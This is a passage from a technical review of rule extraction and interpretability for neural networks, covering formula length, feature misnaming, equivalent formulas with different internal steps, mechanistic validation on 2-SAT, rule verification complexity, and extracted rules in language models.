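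A reliable way to check the English text is to have a second person or model decide each case from the text alone, then have a program compare those decisions with the formula's truth table. If the formula is too long for a full table, the test can focus on cases where dropping a single literal changes the answer. When no literal is redundant, each has at least one such case, so a formula with 30 literals needs at most 30 cases to catch any single omission. Random cases could miss an omission that rarely changes the answer.

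Asking someone to translate the text back into a formula is a less reliable check. Greenman and colleagues, whose study Siu and colleagues review, found that people were fairly good at turning temporal logic into English but made many mistakes turning English into temporal logic. A mismatch could therefore come from the translation back, even if the text is correct. Even a perfect restatement may not help with every task, since the English versions in the capture-the-flag experiment did not improve accuracy.

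### How long a formula can be

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that recommends no more than 32 concepts per explanation. In that study, the largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. These limits apply to the number of concepts, not to how "and", "or" and "not" combine them. For example, parity over eight concepts meets the strictest limit, but its DNF has 128 terms.

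The experiments that varied the size of logical rules give different answers for different tasks.

| Study | Task | Sizes tested | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Predict, verify or answer "what if" with the rules in view | 2 to 10 lines | About 1 second more per line, no clear loss of accuracy |
| Siu and colleagues | Check every possible plan | 17 to 49 symbols | None detected, but accuracy was low throughout |
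| Feldman | Learn a rule from examples and recall it | 3 or 4 features | Lower accuracy |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Choose the more plausible rule | Short and long versions of single rules | Longer rules preferred on two of four topics |

The best-supported claim is that people who are comfortable with logic can apply about ten lines of rules to a single case with few mistakes, if they have the rules in front of them and take their time. These results don't establish ten lines as a maximum, because accuracy had not clearly begun to fall at that point. They also don't show that people can use much longer formulas. Mereani and Howe's exact formula for detecting malicious scripts has 2,560 terms. If each term took one second, checking one script would take more than 40 minutes, and nobody has shown that the time per line or the accuracy would stay the same for a formula that long.

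The limit is much lower for learning and recall, since Feldman's participants had trouble with some rules that involved only three features. The capture-the-flag results don't establish a length limit for checking every case, because people did badly with formulas of 17 to 49 symbols, and shortening a formula within that range made no detectable difference.

All four studies also leave out the network. They score readers against the rule itself, or ask for an opinion about it, whereas someone with an extracted formula usually wants to know what the network will do. Suppose the reader applies the formula correctly with probability r, the formula agrees with the network with probability f, and the two kinds of error are independent. With yes-or-no answers, the reader predicts the network correctly with probability

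r·f + (1 - r)·(1 - f),

where the second part covers cases in which the two errors cancel out.

If a short formula has a fidelity of 90% and people apply it correctly 95% of the time, they predict the network correctly in 86% of cases. An exact but longer formula is better for them only if they can apply it correctly more than 86% of the time. If its length reduces that to 80%, they predict the network better with the short formula. The right length therefore depends on how quickly fidelity rises and people's accuracy in applying the formula falls as it grows. Extraction papers often report fidelity, but people's accuracy has to be measured in an experiment with the people who will use the formula, on the task they will use it for.

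## When a faithful formula still does not explain

Readers can use a formula to predict a network's answers well and still be wrong about which features the network responds to, how it reaches its answers, or what it does with inputs that nobody has tried. This can happen even if the formula is short, gives different answers for different inputs and agrees with the network on 99% of cases, and the readers apply it without mistakes.

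### When a variable has the wrong name

A reader can learn about birds from a formula like "hooked bill and dark feathers" only if its variables track bills and feathers. In the bird task, the variables were scores from a separate network. Suppose most hooked-billed birds in the training photographs were flying over water, and the "hooked bill" score partly responds to water. The formula could still match the classifying network perfectly, because both take the same scores as input. But a reader would expect the wrong answer for a hooked-billed bird in a tree, and a fidelity figure computed from the scores would not reveal the problem.

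Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give a real example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They study attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and use a separate program to split each head's output into features that are each active on only some texts. One feature is active when a text contains "://" and then "com", so the obvious name for it is "end of a web address". But if the word "twitter" also appears, it draws the head's attention away and suppresses the feature, so a better name would be "end of a web address, unless the text contains 'twitter'". People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and those texts don't show the exception.

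Naming variables automatically does not remove the difficulty. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that proposes a name for a feature, tests it on invented texts, and accepts it once it is right on 80% of them and the system's confidence reaches 85%. If a formula used three variables whose names were each right on 80% of texts, and the errors were independent, all three names would be right on only about 51% of texts.

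### Features that always occur together

When two features always occur together in the data, a formula can use either one without losing fidelity. *BoolXLLM* (2026), which uses language models to put Boolean rules into plain English, notes that very different rules can classify about equally well. It groups rules with similar descriptions. This makes the rules easier to survey but doesn't determine which one a given network follows.

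Suppose the bank's files also record P (has a payslip on file), and past applicants had a payslip exactly when they had a job. Four formulas then agree on every past application. The last two columns show their answers for an applicant without debts whose file has been altered so that J and P differ.

| Formula | Job but no payslip | Payslip but no job |
|---|---|---|
| J and (G or not D) | Yes | No |
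| P and (G or not D) | No | Yes |
| J and P and (G or not D) | No | No |
| (J or P) and (G or not D) | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can take one applicant's file and run the network twice, once with only the payslip deleted and once with only the job deleted. If one of the four formulas is right, these two queries will identify it, whereas more ordinary files would not help, however many there were. The difference matters to applicants because, if the network uses P, people whose payslips have gone missing are refused loans and people with forged ones get them.

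Friedman and colleagues did something similar with text. For features in GPT-2's first layer, they added up to four copies of an interfering word, such as "twitter", to the start of texts that contained the activating pattern. On average, the feature's activity fell further as they added copies. In this case, they could have found signs of the effect in ordinary data, since between 5% and 25% of the texts with the pattern already contained an interfering feature.

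### The same answers from different steps

Changing the inputs can show which features affect the answer, but not what the network computes in between. For example, these two formulas both express "exclusive or":

- (x or y) and not (x and y)
- (x and not y) or (y and not x)

The formulas "(x or y) and not (x and y)" and "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" have the same truth table, so no query can distinguish them, but their intermediate steps differ. When x and y are both true, "x or y" and "x and y" in the first formula are both true, while "x and not y" and "y and not x" in the second are both false. Finding out which formula describes a network's computation, if either does, requires looking at the hidden neurons.

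Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on exclusive or. They found 85 subnetworks that each still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each subnetwork, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 in total.

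Another test of two candidate formulas involved swapping hidden values. One could, for example, run the network on one input, replace part of its hidden activity with activity from another input, and check whether the answer changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and between them fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

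Some of this variety probably comes from loose tests. A subnetwork that works alone may not be the part that the full network relies on, and a neuron that takes only a few distinct values can fit many gates. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for what an explanation leaves out. They found that preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate. So even a formula that passes a test of its inner steps may be one of thousands that would pass.

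### A Transformer that solves 2-SAT

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out stricter conditions and applies them to a Transformer trained on 2-SAT. Like 3SAT, 2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes every clause true, but each clause has two literals. The problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the two-layer network answered 99.76% of the test problems correctly.

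The standard fast algorithm for 2-SAT follows chains of implications between literals. Since it is always right, it would agree with the network on 99.76% of the test problems. Despite this high fidelity, it would be a false account of how the network works. Palumbo and colleagues found that the first layer groups the literals into clauses and the second checks assignments. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to problems that certain assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. Checking every assignment is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

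To test such an account, Palumbo and colleagues translate the network's activity into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and translate symbols back into activity. Their four axioms then require the following at every step, up to a small error rate:

1. Running the account from the start up to this step gives the same symbols as the network's translated activity.
2. Running only this step of the account, from the network's own previous state, also gives the same symbols.
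3. Replacing everything in the network up to this step with the account's result leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing only this step also leaves the final answer unchanged.

The first and third axioms are needed because small errors in separate steps can add up.

The paper compares two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is on if any of those assignments satisfies the problem. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent a neuron becoming less active when a certain assignment satisfies the problem. The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence.

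| What the description gets wrong | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description predicts answers better but describes the neurons less well. Someone who measured only fidelity would choose it and rate the standard algorithm, which has an error of 0.24%, about equally good.

The 30.9% error rate is less serious than it looks, because one wrong neuron out of 34 makes the whole state count as wrong. If the errors were independent and equally common across neurons, each neuron's description would be wrong on only about 1.1% of problems. These errors probably have so little effect on the final answer because several neurons can respond to the same satisfiable problem.

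The results also depend on how "on" is translated back into activity. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on from 0.5, but set it to 2 when they translate back. Without this higher value, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of the answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees. The strength of a neuron's activity therefore matters to the network, and a yes-or-no variable leaves it out.

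### Logic read from the weights

Adler and colleagues, who look for logic in the signs of the weights, also trained networks with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on formulas like

(x3 or x11) and (x9 or x12) and ...,

with eight pairs in all. They expected to find groups of hidden neurons that computed each "or", followed by an output neuron that computed the "and". Instead, the groups detected "neither x3 nor x11", "neither x9 nor x12" and so on, and any active group pushed the output towards "no". The network had learned

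not ((not x3 and not x11) or (not x9 and not x12) or ...).

The two formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, under which "not" turns "and" into "or" and "or" into "and". Someone who knows only the training formula can predict every answer the network gets right, but will find no group of neurons that computes "x3 or x11".

Another network, with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, learned to detect four 1s in a row. Its weights showed groups of neurons for each possible position, so the formula "the first four are on, or the second to fifth are on, or ..." seems to describe both the task and the computation. Adler and colleagues built a simple detector from these groups. It missed 7.7% of the positive cases and raised false alarms on 6.8% of the negative ones, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the network. The formula describes the right function but omits part of how the network computes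 it, because the network also uses neurons that push the output towards "no". The detector left out these neurons, which respond to a different pattern, roughly a 1 without a 1 next to it.

Both studies showed that researchers can recover and test a computation in networks with one hidden layer or two Transformer layers. But the researchers knew beforehand what the network was supposed to compute, which made the steps much easier to recognise. Someone studying a network trained on loan records has no target formula to start from.

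### Checking a rule for every input

In the 2-SAT study, the account of the first layer recovered the clauses correctly in all 80,000 test problems. Palumbo and colleagues still report a possible error rate of up to 0.0000374, because seeing no errors in n cases allows an error rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to the 10,000 random queries that all gave 0. The bound for the 2-SAT account covers only problems generated at random in the same way as the test problems.

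Ruling out all errors requires a proof. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, a rule has the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". Two rules are enough to check a whole formula: if the formula is true, the network answers yes, and if it is false, the network answers no. A term can be checked against a single neuron by setting every input outside the term to its worst value, as Tsukimoto did. That doesn't work with a hidden layer, because an input can raise one hidden neuron and lower another, so it has no single worst value.

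For ReLU networks, a program can go through the combinations of neurons that are on and off. Once it fixes a combination, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks the rule. For example, the loan neuron equals ReLU(z) - ReLU(z - 1), where z = G + J - D and the inputs can be fractions. The rule to check is "if D is at least 0.5, and G and J are at most 0.5, the output is at most 0.5".

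- If both ReLUs are off, the output is 0, so the rule holds.
- If only ReLU(z) is on, the output is z, which is at most 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the rule holds.
- If both are on, z is above 1, which the rule's condition makes impossible.
- ReLU(z - 1) can't be on while ReLU(z) is off.

These four cases prove the rule for infinitely many inputs. With 50 ReLUs, however, there can be about 10^15 combinations.

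The paper proves that checking such rules is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for threshold networks whose weights are all -1, 0 or 1. A counterexample is a short certificate that a rule is false, but no certificate of reasonable length is known for every true rule. A program may still check rules quickly on many networks. Using M-of-N rules does not make the worst case easier.

A second theorem is that a finite list of true rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output for every input only if that output is constant. Each rule only restricts the output to some range over some region. If the output varies within a region, shifting the values slightly there can produce a different network that obeys the same rules. For example, the rule "If income is between 30,000 and 40,000, the score is between 0.6 and 0.7" doesn't determine the score at 35,000, and adding more rules of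 this kind can only narrow the range.

The theorem applies to exact outputs on continuous inputs. With yes-or-no inputs, one rule per row of the truth table determines every output. The theorem also doesn't apply to an exact Łukasiewicz formula, which calculates the output instead of giving a range.

### Interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against explaining networks after training in the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that agrees with a model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in. If it agrees on every case, it could replace the model. Rudin also argues that for tables of meaningful features, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. For example, a short list of rules about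 age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used.

This argument is strong for tasks like sorting mushrooms or predicting income, where a few literals or 16 rules matched or nearly matched a network. It also partly solves the payslip problem, because if the formula is the model, a formula that mentions payslips correctly describes what the model uses. But an interpretable model can still have misnamed variables.

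Leandro similarly complains that rules extracted after training leave an "irreducible fidelity gap", whereas a crystallized network's formula matches the network exactly. "Irreducible" is too strong, because several methods extract exact, though long, rules from trained networks. Crystallization itself closes the gap only by changing the network. A formula that matches the network exactly can still misdescribe the task, as the clause lost on MONK-3 showed.

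The usual reply to Rudin is that an approximation can be good enough for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute between two groups of researchers. One group warned that interventions on hidden activity can switch on pathways that are normally dormant, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. The other group replied that people could still use its explanation to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once it is clear what each explanation is for.

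Whether the North bank's formula, "J and (not D or G)", is accurate enough depends on its purpose. It agrees with the network on 98.4% of applicants, which is good enough for forecasting how many loans the bank will grant. But all its errors are on people with a guarantor, no job and no debts. The network always lends to these people, so an adviser who relied on the formula would always wrongly tell them not to apply. Users therefore need to know where the errors are as well as the error rate.

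On balance, Rudin is right about new systems for which a short formula is nearly as accurate as a network. The reply to Rudin is stronger when a network has already made decisions that someone needs to examine, or when no short formula is accurate enough, as is clearest with language models.

### Formulas inside language models

As of late 2026, researchers have extracted formulas and short programs for parts of language models and for small Transformers trained on one task, but not for a whole language model. *NEUROLOGIC*'s formulas for DistilBERT, for example, cover a single classification task.

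Friedman and colleagues use rules to describe single attention features in GPT-2 small. A typical rule is "the text contains 'If', and the current word is 'then'", and a feature's full description joins many such pairs with "or". They report that about 100 pairs per feature, or some 200 literals, describe a majority of features well. The rules fit worse in later layers. Exceptions like "twitter" are common, though the paper gives three different figures for the share of features that have one: over a fourth, over a third and a majority.

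The test was also fairly easy. For each feature it used the 100 texts with the highest activity and 100 with none, which leaves out weak activity and makes active cases far too common. Suppose a set of rules catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly fires on 5% of the inactive ones. In a balanced sample, 95% of its positive predictions are right, but if the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary text, that share falls to 15% there.

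*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts short programs instead of formulas, so that one description can cover texts of different lengths. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a Transformer. The method first translates the network into a program with the same behaviour, then removes every part that has little effect on the answers. For two networks that find the most frequent letter in a text, the first step produced programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both to three lines, which count the letters and pick the most common.

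Huang and colleagues trained small Transformers on texts of up to 50 symbols and tested them on texts of up to 150. Extraction succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where the network performed well on the longer texts, and on none of the six where it did not. Success meant that the program matched the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs, so some of these programs may differ from the network on as many as one input in ten. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data are too varied, but suggest it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

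Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, tested models of up to seven billion weights on simple arithmetic. They looked for neurons where replacing the neuron's activity with its average changes whether the answer is correct. They then extracted a rule for when each neuron has this effect, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". The last column counts the neurons whose rule had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes on held-out problems.

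| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Neurons found | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

For every correct answer, there was at least one neuron on the list whose replacement made the answer wrong. This is causal evidence, which a formula fitted only to the model's answers can't provide. But a correlation of 0.70 is a modest standard. In the earlier example with rare answers, a formula that flagged 50 right cases and 50 wrong ones had a correlation of 0.69. When Sovrano and colleagues scored the rules on all the data, only 41 neurons in Qwen2-7B met the same standard, so the count of 114 may be too high.

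The faster search also missed neurons. An exhaustive check of part of Qwen2-7B found 160 neurons that could turn correct answers into wrong ones and 168 that could turn wrong answers into correct ones. The faster search found 120 of the first group and 11 of the second. The rules describe when the model depends on a particular neuron, but they don't explain how it adds two numbers.
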